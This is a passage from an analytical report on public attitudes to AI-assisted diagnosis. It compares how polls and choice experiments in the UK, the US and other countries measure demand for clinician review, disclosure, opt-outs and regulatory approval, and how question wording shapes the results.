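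If the finding holds up, it is most damaging to case-by-case review, which relies on reviewers to catch the software's errors but would gradually weaken their ability to do so. Limited autonomy has a similar problem, because the software passes its hard cases to clinicians. Toma and Yusupov argue that automating the routine cases leaves people with only the hardest ones and weakens their expertise.

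The Córdoba figures suggest that the effect could be good or bad. Radiologists there would have read only the riskier 36% of scans. About 21 in every 1,000 of these showed a cancer that at least one of the strategies found, compared with 8 in 1,000 overall. Radiologists would have seen far fewer normal scans, which may be a loss, especially for trainees. But each scan they read would have been more than twice as likely to show a cancer, which might keep them more alert.

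A hospital could measure this itself by switching the software off on randomly chosen days and tracking what its doctors find. Patients on those days would lose the software's help, so the hospital would need to limit the number of days, and it would then take a long time to detect a fall of 6 points.

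## What public surveys find about AI-assisted diagnosis

Headlines about opinion polls often report that the public wants humans to oversee clinical AI, but that can mean four things. People may want to be told when AI is used in their care (disclosure) or to be able to refuse it (consent). They may also want a regulator to check the software before hospitals use it (approval) or a clinician to check its decisions (review). A health service can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. IDx-DR, for instance, has a regulator's authorisation but gives its results without a clinician's review.

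### How the wording changes the answer

The most detailed recent survey is King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). The polling company Focaldata questioned 2,093 UK adults from an online panel between 24 and 30 March 2026, and weighted the answers to match the population. It asked whether they supported the NHS using AI to help staff make clinical decisions, such as what illness a patient has or how to treat it. Opinion was split, with 37% in support and 38% opposed, but more people were strongly opposed (15%) than strongly supportive (8%). Women were more likely than men to be opposed (46% compared with 30%).

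The question is about software that only helps a doctor, so fear of machines acting alone can't easily explain the 38%. Promising these people that a doctor will stay in charge might not persuade them either, because the question already implied that.

Results from American polls vary considerably with the wording of the question. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 60% said they would be uncomfortable with AI being used in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% said they would be comfortable. The question was about a provider who "relied on AI", according to the local news report *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026). In a Gallup poll published two weeks later, over half of US adults were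 comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

Gallup's question gave AI at least as large a role as Pew's did, yet more people accepted it. The promise of an override probably made the difference, since a doctor who "relies on" AI sounds like one who has stopped checking. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a still lower figure, with one American in four comfortable with a doctor's use of AI. A campaigner could therefore quote anything from a quarter to more than half, using polls published within six weeks of each other. Vaidya also reports that patients are more open to AI decisions than their providers assume, so doctors' associations may underestimate this openness when they speak for patients.

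Answers also depend on the task, and Yam and colleagues asked about eight. About 78% of respondents were open to AI translating for a patient, including 26% who would allow it without human review. About half or more would accept AI analysing scans and explaining test results if a human reviewed the work. For decisions on insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to play no part and only 5% would let it decide alone. Few respondents wanted AI to diagnose alone either.

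### Whether a clinician must always check

King's College London asked when, if ever, people would be comfortable with AI decisions about their care that no professional had reviewed. They could choose as many answers as they liked:

- None, because a professional will always have to review the decisions: 36%
- Only for minor or non-urgent conditions: 27%
- Once AI has proved as accurate as professionals: 23%
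- Once AI has proved more accurate than professionals: 23%
- Where it would cut waiting times significantly: 16%

The survey does not show that the other 64% would let AI act alone. Someone who ticked only "minor or non-urgent" might accept software's advice about a cold but insist on a doctor for a lump, and others may have had no opinion. The published figures are consistent with anywhere from 27% to 64% of people accepting unreviewed AI in at least one circumstance, depending on how much the answers overlap. The survey's own summary puts the share at around one in four, close to the bottom of that range.

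The two answers about accuracy are also hard to interpret. Anyone who would accept software as accurate as a doctor should also accept software that is more accurate, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Both are 23%, which could mean that the same people ticked both answers, or that many people ticked only the lowest standard they would accept. The share who would let a more accurate AI decide alone could therefore be anywhere from 23% to 46%.

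In a second question, 55% of people said that if an AI system approved by the NHS disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, they would want a second doctor to review it before anyone made a decision. Another 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, and 9% would want to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% would follow the AI, even though that option specified that evidence showed it was more accurate than doctors in such cases.

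So 81% wanted a doctor to settle the disagreement. This is not quite a rejection of the AI, because the second doctor might agree with it, and people could choose only one answer. Using a second doctor could be expensive, though. In LungIMPACT, qXR and the human report differed on at least one finding in 30% of X-rays. A hospital that sent all of these to a second doctor would need many more readers, so it would have to decide which disagreements matter enough to send.

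The largest survey of patients, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), found a similar preference. Between February and November 2023, 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries filled in questionnaires. Asked who should make a diagnosis if an AI were about as accurate as doctors, 72.9% wanted doctors and AI to work together, with doctors making the final decision. Another 13.6% wanted the two to have equal authority, and 2.5% wanted them to work together with the AI deciding. The remaining patients wanted either doctors to work without AI (6.6%) or AI to work without doctors (4.4%).

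In the same questionnaire, 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. Many of these people must also have chosen to give doctors the final say. The two answers are consistent because a person can trust software and still prefer a doctor, especially when both are described as equally accurate and choosing the doctor means giving nothing up. Choice experiments test the strength of this preference better because they make people give something up.

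Patients told the UK National Commission that AI should support clinical decisions, not replace them. But "support" could mean software that a doctor consults occasionally, or software whose every answer a doctor has to approve.

### A doctor at the end of a long shift

In a small experiment, King's College London also divided its respondents into two groups and asked whom they would trust more to get the right outcome in four situations. One group compared an AI system with "a doctor", and the other with "a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift".

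The first group preferred the doctor in every case. The gap was widest for psychological therapy, where 78% trusted the doctor more and 5% trusted the AI more. It was narrower for detecting skin cancer from photographs (51% and 17%), a task for which developers have been building image-reading software for years.

Mentioning the doctor's long shift lowered trust in the doctor more than it raised trust in the AI. For predicting which patients were most at risk of a stroke, the share who trusted the doctor more was 58% in the first group and 45% in the second, while the share who trusted the AI more was 13% and 18%. A rise in people giving no clear answer seems to account for nearly half of the doctor's lost support.

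When a survey question about clinician review mentions "a doctor", most people presumably imagine one who is rested and paying attention. A radiologist who has accepted several hundred AI outputs since the morning is likely to be more tired and less attentive. Public support for human review may therefore be support for more careful review than a busy hospital provides.

### Why the youngest adults are the most opposed

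The age differences in the UK survey look contradictory. Young adults were the most opposed to AI that helps doctors, but the least likely to insist that a professional always review its decisions. (The middle column adds two rounded figures, so it may be a point out.)

| Age | People surveyed | Oppose AI helping with clinical decisions | Say a professional must always review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 222 | 49% | 21% |
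| 25–34 | 356 | 36% | 30% |
| 35–44 | 337 | 38% | 30% |
| 45–54 | 354 | 35% | 36% |
| 55–64 | 331 | 41% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 494 | 36% | 47% |

Among people aged 18 to 24, 49% opposed the use of clinical AI and 21% insisted on constant review. Even if everyone who insisted on review also opposed AI, at least 28% of the age group opposed it without insisting on review. A doctor's check on every decision was therefore apparently not the main issue for more than half of the young opponents.

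Answers to the two questions may differ because the questions are about different software. The first is about the NHS using AI, which most people will take to mean the AI that exists now. The second includes conditions, such as proof that the AI is as accurate as a professional. A student who has seen a chatbot invent references might oppose the use of current AI but accept AI that met those conditions.

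Older and younger people may also connect the two questions differently. A woman of 70 may support AI in the NHS because she assumes that her doctor will check it, in which case her support depends on that check. Young adults may have objections that a doctor's review would not address. Yam and colleagues cite separate Pew research in which young Americans were increasingly wary of AI and worried that it would take jobs.

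The UK survey can't show which explanation is right. It also included only 222 people aged 18 to 24. If they were a random sample, the 13-point gap in opposition between the youngest and oldest groups would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The 26-point gap on review is much less likely to be due to chance.

In American data, the young adults' pessimism appears to be real and fairly new. In 2022, 29% of US adults under 30 expected the use of AI to lead to worse health for patients. By June 2026, that share had risen to 45%, while 31% expected better health. Among people aged 65 and over, 42% expected better health, up 8 points since 2022, and 26% expected worse. Busch and colleagues surveyed patients in 2023 and found no significant link between age and general attitudes to medical AI.

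### Being told, and being able to refuse

Demand for disclosure is strong and varies little by age. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, which draws on the same June survey, 81% of US adults said a provider should tell them if AI helps to make a diagnosis. The same share said this about analysing scans, compared with 72% for taking notes during an appointment and 56% for scheduling one. Being told was very or extremely important to 68% of those under 30 and 76% of those aged 65 and over.

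Race made a larger difference. For diagnosis, 86% of white adults wanted to be told, compared with 72% of Hispanic and 64% of Black adults. This may be surprising, given how often medical software and devices have worked less well for Black patients. Part of the gap between Black and white adults comes from uncertainty, since 15% of Black adults and 7% of white adults were not sure.

Hospitals do not seem to be meeting this demand. Only 16% of Americans said a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said none had and 46% did not know. Some of the 37% are probably wrong, since patients would not notice software that reads a scan in the background. In the UK, King's College London cites a finding by the Patients Association, a charity, that only 10% of patients report being clearly told when AI plays a part in their care.

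People without this information can guess badly. The typical UK respondent thought that 39% of GPs (general practitioners, the UK's family doctors) used AI in clinical decisions. In a 2025 survey of GPs, the figure was 8%.

Consent goes further than disclosure because it gives the patient some control. Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. While 21% were comfortable with the say they had, 63% wanted more. But "more say" could mean a right of refusal, a form to sign, or a doctor who asks what the patient thinks.

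The UK survey was more precise, describing four uses of AI, from flagging concerns on an X-ray to deciding a patient's place in the queue. For each use, 58–63% of people thought the NHS should tell patients in advance and let them opt out. Another 16–18% wanted notice without an opt-out, so roughly three quarters wanted patients to be told. A further 16–19% thought the NHS need not tell patients at all.

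An opt-out is also weaker than asking for permission, because the hospital goes ahead unless the patient objects. The survey did not include an option to require the patient's agreement first.

The NHS has no duty to offer an opt-out when AI helps clinicians to treat a patient. It must tell patients if AI will process their personal data, but for most tools a privacy notice on a website is enough. An opt-out would be easy to offer for a note-taking tool, since the doctor could type the notes instead. It would take more work where a hospital had reorganised its work around the software. With the MASAI trial's form of breast screening, for example, each woman who opted out would need almost one extra human reading. The total extra work would depend on how many people opted out, which is probably far fewer than the number who want the right to do so.

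Interviews help explain why people disagree about consent. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland. Some thought patients should give explicit consent to AI. Others thought it unnecessary, and members of the public said they trusted their clinicians' decision to use it. On this view, consent matters less to a patient who trusts the doctor. Both groups wanted human oversight, along with other assurance that the software had been properly tested. Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common these opinions are.

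### Approval and blame

In the UK survey, 76% of respondents said that AI tools for patient care should have official approval even if this slows their adoption. Another 17% preferred to let doctors choose tools without official approval so that the NHS could adopt them quickly. This second view was more common among NHS workers (27%), though only 193 of them took part.

This is good evidence that the public wants regulation, but it shows very little about how strict people want it to be. Respondents were not told how long the delay would be or whether anyone would suffer because of it. The alternative was also extreme, since hardly anyone in the debate proposes no approval at all. People who favour a long trial before approval and people who favour the UK Commission's quicker, staged authorisation would probably have given the same answer.

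Wanting AI to be approved is also different from wanting its decisions reviewed, although both appear in headlines as "oversight". About twice as many people chose official approval (76%) as said that a professional must always review AI's decisions (36%). The comparison is rough, because one question made people choose between two options and the other offered a list. Still, the figures give some support to the view that regulators and hospitals should do most of the overseeing.

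King's College London then asked whom people would hold most responsible if a problem was missed on a scan or X-ray where a professional had used AI:

| Most responsible | Share |
|---|---|
| The doctor or other professional using the AI | 34% |
| The NHS trust or hospital that introduced it | 24% |
| No single party, because they would share responsibility | 20% |
| The regulators that approved it | 10% |
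| The company that developed it | 6% |

More people would put the main blame on the clinician than on any other single party, and the fewest would put it on the developer. This fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to the machine takes the blame for its failures. But 40% would mainly blame an organisation (the hospital, the regulators or the company), which is more than would mainly blame the clinician.

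The scenario also leaves out facts that would matter in court, such as whether the doctor looked at the scan and whether the tumour was easy to see. Because a professional uses the software in the scenario, the answers don't show whom people would blame for an autonomous system's mistake.

### How patients differ between countries

The preference for doctors to make the final decision held everywhere that Busch and colleagues looked, although its strength varied. These are the answers to their question about an AI as accurate as doctors:

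| Region | Patients who answered | Doctors and AI together, doctors decide | Doctors alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 5,012 | 77% | 7% | 3% |
| Asia | 3,305 | 67% | 6% | 7% |
| North America | 2,157 | 74% | 5% | 6% |
| South America | 1,244 | 72% | 9% | 3% |
| Africa | 720 | 69% | 7% | 3% |
| Australia | 214 | 80% | 5% | 3% |

In every region, fewer than one in ten patients wanted doctors to work without AI, and fewer than one in ten wanted AI to work without doctors. Support for AI alone was about three times as high in the Global South (7.7%) as in the Global North (2.6%). This may be because doctors are scarcer in the Global South, but the survey didn't test that explanation.

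Views often differed more between individuals than between regions. Among patients who had never heard of AI, 38% had a positive view of its use in medicine, compared with 83% of those who called themselves experts. Views were positive among 59% of men and 56% of women, a much smaller gap than the 16-point difference between the sexes in opposition in the UK.

The most striking difference was by health. Among patients, 56% of those who described their health as very poor had a negative view of medical AI, compared with 7% of those who described it as very good. If this is right, the people most likely to need the software are the least willing to accept it. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care may have made sicker patients more sceptical.

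Another possible explanation is that some patients in Africa ticked the same column all the way down the page. Only 203 patients reported very poor health, and 57 of them were in Africa, which supplied 5% of the sample. On many other questions, roughly 50 to 75 African patients also chose the most negative answer.

The survey also asked patients to choose between more missed diagnoses and more false alarms, a trade-off that developers have to make. An AI that misses almost nothing but often raises false alarms was preferred by 46%, while 36% preferred one that almost never raises a false alarm but sometimes misses a diagnosis. These results are too close to give manufacturers clear guidance on where to set a threshold.

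Patients had firmer views on explanations. Seventy per cent preferred an AI whose reasoning they could follow to a more accurate one they could not follow. The question did not specify how much accuracy they would lose. Patients may value explanations for their own sake, but the experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect explanations to make patients' care safer.

These patients were not a random sample. Staff handed out the questionnaires or displayed them in waiting rooms, and about half the responses came from radiology departments. The answers are also three years old, and Hellmich (2025) quotes one of the senior researchers, Keno Bressem, as saying that attitudes may have changed as language models improved. The team is repeating the survey with the same questions. *Barriers and Facilitators to Patient Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a systematic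 review, also includes old answers. It lists papers published in 2024 that surveyed patients in Turkey, Singapore and Saudi Arabia in 2021 or 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released.

### Whether familiarity brings trust

Many supporters of clinical AI expect people to accept it as they get used to it. Michael Sobolev of the University of Southern California and Patrycja Sleboda of Baruch College drew the same conclusion from two nationally representative American surveys, which they presented in December 2025. In the first, only 17% of people said they trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. In the second, ecancer reports, people read about an AI tool that looks for early signs of cervical cancer in images and rated their reactions from 1 to 5. "Potential" got the highest average score and "fear" the lowest.

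In Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026), Sobolev says the results show how learning about real examples can help build trust. They don't really show that, because the surveys asked different questions. It is easier to agree that a cancer test has potential than to agree that AI is as good as an expert. To test the claim, the researchers could have asked the 17% question before and after people read about the tool.

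People who had used ChatGPT were more positive about medical AI, but this may be because people who like new technology are more likely to try ChatGPT. The data may also be out of date, since only 21% of respondents had used ChatGPT, while Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 33% of US adults had already used an AI chatbot by August 2024.

Since then, wider use of AI has not clearly made people more accepting of it. A January 2026 poll of 1,007 US adults commissioned by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. A poll of this size has a margin of error of 3.5 points, and the difference between two such polls has a margin of about 5, so the fall is probably real. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient also fell, from 64% to 55%.

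Ravi Tripathi, the centre's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual cycle of hype around a new technology and expects openness to rise again within two to five years. That may happen, but two polls aren't enough to distinguish a cycle from a lasting decline. Yam and colleagues found little overall change between 2022 and 2026 in whether Americans expect AI to improve patients' health, although the views of young and old moved in opposite directions. In June, 37% expected better health and 36% worse.

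Experience of chatbots in consultations may affect patients' comfort with them more than general experience with chatbots does. In the UK survey, 8% of people said a GP or other professional had used an AI chatbot during a consultation with them, and 54% of this group had felt comfortable about it. Among everyone else, 24% thought they would feel comfortable. The group was small (171 people), and doctors may have been more willing to use a chatbot in front of patients who seemed relaxed about it.

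### Using a chatbot instead of a doctor

Many people already use medical AI that no clinician reviews. In the UK survey, 15% of all adults had asked a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, and 10% had used one for mental health support instead of seeing a trained professional. Their most common reasons for using chatbots for health were convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and not knowing whether a problem was serious enough for a GP (39%). A quarter said they had been waiting too long for NHS services.

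American figures vary widely. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reports that 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, and that 62% use it to understand symptoms before deciding whether to seek care. In Pew Research Center's June survey, half of chatbot users, or a little over a quarter of all adults, had used one to try to find the cause of symptoms. The Ohio State survey may have covered AI summaries in search results as well as chatbots. People also differ widely on what makes a health decision important.

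This behaviour doesn't necessarily contradict wanting a clinician's review. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash chooses what to ask, can ignore the answer and can still see a doctor. A hospital patient whose scan the software has cleared may not know that it produced a result they could question.

About three quarters of people who had used a chatbot for health said it had encouraged them to seek professional advice at some point. But 21% of these users (about 9% of all respondents) said they had decided not to seek professional advice because of something a chatbot told them. King's College London notes that some of them will have had minor problems that didn't need a doctor, but that there is no way to tell which.

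Only 16% of the UK public said much shorter waits would make them comfortable with AI deciding without a professional's review. Someone who has waited three weeks for an appointment about a lump might answer differently, because their alternative to unreviewed AI may be no prompt advice.

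## How people weigh a clinician's presence against accuracy

In most polls, respondents can rate accuracy, official approval and a doctor's review all as very important without having to choose between them. Health services do have to choose, because a doctor who checks AI results has less time for other patients.

A conjoint experiment, also called a discrete choice experiment, makes people choose too. Researchers describe two invented options, vary their features at random and ask each person to pick one. Over thousands of choices between medical visits, the visits with a clinician and the visits without one have about the same mix of accuracy, approvals and other features. If people pick visits with a clinician more often than chance would explain, the clinician must be the reason.

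### Two visits for a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 3,000 US adults, mostly in December 2024. Participants imagined having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. At a nearby medical facility, a booth would photograph it and an AI model would make an initial diagnosis. Each person compared six pairs of visits, all of which used AI and cost the same. One pair looked like this:

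| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the training data | Disproportionately white, male and wealthy | None |
| AI's performance | Better than a specialist | About the same as a GP |
| Clinician present | Yes | No |
| FDA approval | No | Yes |
| Certified by the local hospital | Yes | No |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | No | No |

One person's answer to this pair reveals little, because visit 1 has both the better AI and the clinician. The random variation across 36,000 visits separates the two:

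| Feature | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing the visit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +32.5 |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 |
| AI about the same as a GP | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Representative training data | No information | +11.9 |
| Skewed training data | No information | No significant change |
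| FDA approval | No approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | +7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues write that people were "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit with a clinician, but the difference is 18.4 percentage points, so people chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. Many of the pairs people chose between had a clinician in both visits or in neither, which dilutes the effect. When only one visit had a clinician, people must have chosen it about 68% of the time.

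According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, the AI's accuracy "outweighed every other attribute". That is true when the least accurate AI in the experiment is compared with the most accurate, but the least accurate is worse than a GP, and few hospitals would knowingly use it. In *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 28 such experiments, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature's apparent importance depends on how widely the researchers vary it. Improving the AI from a GP's level to better than a specialist's is worth 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 for a clinician's presence.

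If the effects simply add up, these averages also predict how people would choose between two visits, one with an AI that outperforms specialists but no clinician, and one with a clinician and a less accurate AI. About 61% would choose the clinician if the less accurate AI matched a specialist, 55% if it matched a GP, and 36% if it was worse than a GP. Most people would apparently give up some accuracy to have a clinician there, but not if the AI was worse than a GP. These figures are rough because the study estimated each feature's average effect, not the effects of particular combinations.

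Each of the three approvals mattered less than a clinician did. Together they would be worth 30 points if their effects added up, but they may not, since a third certificate probably reassures people less than the first. Local certification counted for least, even though it is the only one of the three that could show whether the AI works at the hospital using it.

Telling people that the training data were skewed towards wealthy white men did not put them off any more than telling them nothing about the data. Those told nothing may have assumed the data were just as skewed, or those told about the skew may not have seen how it could affect their own diagnosis. Either way, a manufacturer with skewed data would have lost nothing in this experiment by disclosing it.

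"Clinician present" is ambiguous. Bracic and colleagues use it to represent a person who oversees the AI's decision, but participants learned only that a clinician would be there during the visit. Some may have wanted the clinician to check the diagnosis, while others may have wanted somebody to prescribe a cream or explain how scabies spreads. A clinician who did that without questioning the AI would have satisfied the second group.

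Because all the visits cost the same, the experiment also can't show what people would pay, or how long they would wait, for a clinician. Zhang and colleagues cite a few estimates from other studies. In an Australian experiment on radiotherapy, members of the public would pay about US$79 for AI that assisted staff instead of acting alone. In a related experiment, radiotherapy professionals would give up 111 minutes of saved time to stop accuracy from falling, and 32 minutes to have AI that only assisted.

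### Labels for a heart monitor

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, 2026) comes closer to testing how patients value a clinician's review. In it, 340 US patients compared labels for an invented smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. Some labels stated that the patient's own healthcare provider had verified the results. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, picked the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

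| Information on the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High accuracy instead of low | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Provider oversight | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Patients opt in to data sharing instead of opting out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
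| External validation instead of internal | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Audits before problems arise instead of after | No significant change | No significant change |

The top four are too close together to rank with much confidence, but approval raised trust the most, while oversight raised willingness to use the device the most. People may accept a device they only half trust if somebody they know is checking it. Oversight raised willingness by 30 points among patients aged 55 or over, compared with 13 or 14 among younger patients. This fits the UK survey, in which older people were the most likely to insist on a professional's review.

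The small effect of external validation is more troubling, because such validation is much better evidence that the app will work for a new patient. Zhu's team suggests that patients found the information about validation too abstract, and that words such as "tested and evaluated" may have sounded reassuring in either version.

In a second experiment, the same patients rated labels one at a time. A statement about provider oversight made them less inclined to seek a second opinion. That is reasonable if the provider catches most errors, but otherwise the label discourages patients from getting a second opinion that might have caught them. Zhu's team warns that trust in a provider can lead patients to expect too much of the AI.

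### Doctors who advertise their use of AI

Bracic's and Zhu's participants could choose only between options that used AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, instead varied whether a doctor used AI at all. They showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. One version did not mention AI, and the others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

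People rated doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI and 3.16 when it mentioned AI for diagnosis. These effects were fairly small, and average willingness stayed above the midpoint. But willingness also fell, to 3.32, when the doctor used AI only for administration. Administrative use does not affect who makes the diagnosis, so requiring doctors to review AI diagnoses would not remove this objection.

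The team's next experiment, *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared doctors who "use" AI with doctors who "never use" it. The 1,030 participants were less willing to book an appointment with the AI users or to follow their treatment plans. They also would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much to see them. The effect was stronger among people under 45, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

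Part of this gap may come from extra trust in doctors who say they do not use AI. Chen and Cui tested this with 1,762 American adults by including a doctor whose profile did not mention AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* reports that trust was highest when the doctor explicitly did not use AI and lowest when the doctor used it extensively. The gap therefore seems to reflect both this extra trust and a loss of trust in doctors who use AI.

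These findings are compatible with Bracic and colleagues' results. People want a clinician involved if AI is going to be used, but many who will be seeing a doctor anyway would prefer that the doctor not use AI. The advertisements also gave no information about accuracy, so readers may have concluded that the doctor needed help.

Patients sound more relaxed about AI when they discuss their own doctors. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of a doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some said it might improve. They were thinking of doctors they had known for years rather than a stranger in an advertisement, and they may have misjudged how they would react.

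Most people want doctors to disclose their use of AI, but a doctor who does so may lose patients to one who uses the same software without telling them. A duty to disclose that applied to every doctor would remove the advantage of keeping quiet.

### An AI clinic instead of a specialist

In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that their family doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea and wanted a second opinion. Participants could choose a human specialist or a clinic where a nurse would take samples and AI would do all of the analysis. After weighting to match the population, 52.9% chose the specialist and 47.1% the AI clinic.

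The researchers randomly added or changed details. When the family doctor said that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.48, enough to turn an even split into about 60–40. A recommendation from the family doctor had a smaller effect, enough to turn an even split into about 56–44. The illness made no significant difference, which is surprising because leukaemia can kill and many people in the UK survey would accept unreviewed AI only for minor conditions.

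In some versions of the experiment, the family doctor promised to explain the results and incorporate them into a final opinion. In the others, the patient would get only an electronic message with the diagnosis and next steps. The promise was the closest the experiment came to clinician review, and it did not significantly change the share of people who chose AI. This seems to conflict with Bracic's result, but the promise also covered the specialist's results, so it gave people little extra reason to choose the AI clinic. They may also have doubted that a family doctor could correct a leukaemia diagnosis.

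*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026), a survey of 524 US adults, found far less support for AI. Asked which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis, 62.8% chose a doctor working without AI, 26.7% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and only 7.8% chose AI that makes the diagnosis first and a doctor who reviews it. Case-by-case review often follows this last arrangement in practice, so a law requiring such review could leave patients with an arrangement that few respondents trusted most.

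Kirchberger's respondents were volunteers from a commercial panel, and two thirds were men. The question also gave no information about accuracy. When Busch and colleagues specified that the AI was about as accurate as doctors, only 6.6% of patients wanted doctors to work without it. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, likewise found that most patients preferred doctors who use AI as support, and that some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate.

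Official approval is popular too. *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Carmona Clavijo, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 982 US adults who imagined that their doctor used AI to look for diabetic eye disease. Of these, 67% said it was fairly or very true that FDA approval was important to them. People who were comfortable with the AI cared more about approval, although the researchers had expected them to care less. Republicans, and Black and Hispanic respondents, were less likely to consider it important. Respondents rated the importance of approval without having to give anything up for it, so the 67% can't be compared with the 11.1 points that Bracic and colleagues measured.

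### What preference can justify

Supporters of required review can argue that patients' wishes matter even when they are unrelated to safety. Patients can refuse an operation for reasons their surgeon thinks are poor, so perhaps they should also be able to refuse a diagnosis by software alone. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 patient advisers rated AI making treatment decisions autonomously at 1.4 out of 5. The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white, but few people in larger surveys want AI to decide alone either.

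Respect for consent is a better argument for giving patients a right to a clinician than for requiring one. When only one of the two visits in Bracic and colleagues' study had a clinician, people chose the visit without one about a third of the time, presumably often because its AI was better. A requirement would remove that option. Supporters of a requirement could reply that a right alone would create two classes of care, with clinicians for patients who can pay or wait and software for everyone else. That is a serious reply, but Bracic and colleagues raise the concern that requiring a clinician would limit how far AI could extend care to places with few doctors.

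Another argument for clinician review is that patients may stay away without it. Suppose 100 people have a disease. If software alone finds it in 90% of those who attend, and 60 attend, it finds 54 cases. A service with a clinician might find only 80%, but if 75 people attend, it finds 60 cases. Some evidence suggests that people avoid AI. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* cites an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which 40% of people enrolled for a free stress diagnosis by a human and 26% for an equally accurate one by a computer.

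Convenience can outweigh this reluctance. In the American trial of AI eye screening, young people with diabetes were far more likely to complete an examination if their clinic offered the test on the spot. A rule that made patients wait for a clinician could therefore reduce attendance. Requiring a doctor for the sake of trust would also not have reassured the people who were reluctant to follow an AI-using doctor's treatment plan, because they already had a doctor in charge.

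Opponents of required review can also point out that popularity is a poor measure of safety. The patients in Zhu's study gave external validation almost no weight. People value FDA approval, but *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 519 public summaries of FDA-reviewed AI devices and found substantial gaps in every kind of evidence it looked for. People can also trust AI too much. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) ran three experiments with about 100 people each and found that participants considered AI's medical answers as valid as doctors', even though the AI's answers had low accuracy.

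It is also unclear which preference a legislator should follow. Support for a doctor working without AI ranges from 6.6% to 62.8%, depending on the question and who answers it. Nearly half of Robertson's respondents chose an AI clinic, and a sentence about accuracy changed some people's choice. Supporters of human oversight can fairly answer that people should change their minds when they learn something relevant, and that the wish for a clinician's involvement appears in most of these studies, whatever the wording.

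How to interpret this preference depends on why people want the clinician. Bracic's participants knew how accurate the AI was, but not how accurate the AI and the clinician would be together. If they assumed that the clinician would catch most of the AI's mistakes, the experiments on wrong advice suggest that they would be right in some settings and wrong in others. If they wanted company, an explanation or someone to hold responsible, they might still prefer a clinician after learning that review catches few errors. But not all of those wishes require a clinician to approve each output, since a nurse could explain a result that no doctor had checked.

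Supporters could settle this by repeating the rash experiment with the error rate for each whole visit, including whatever the clinician catches or adds. They would also need to vary the wait, because choosing a clinician is easy when one is available immediately at no extra cost. If people still chose the clinician despite more errors and a two-week delay, the case for respecting that preference would be much stronger. In *AI as Doctors*, Chan and Cutler (2026) have registered an experiment that measures how much people would pay to have a clinician rather than AI, or the reverse. Experiments in real clinics would be better still. Duong and colleagues, who studied consumers' views of AI in healthcare, have called for studies during actual AI-supported care, epocrates reports.

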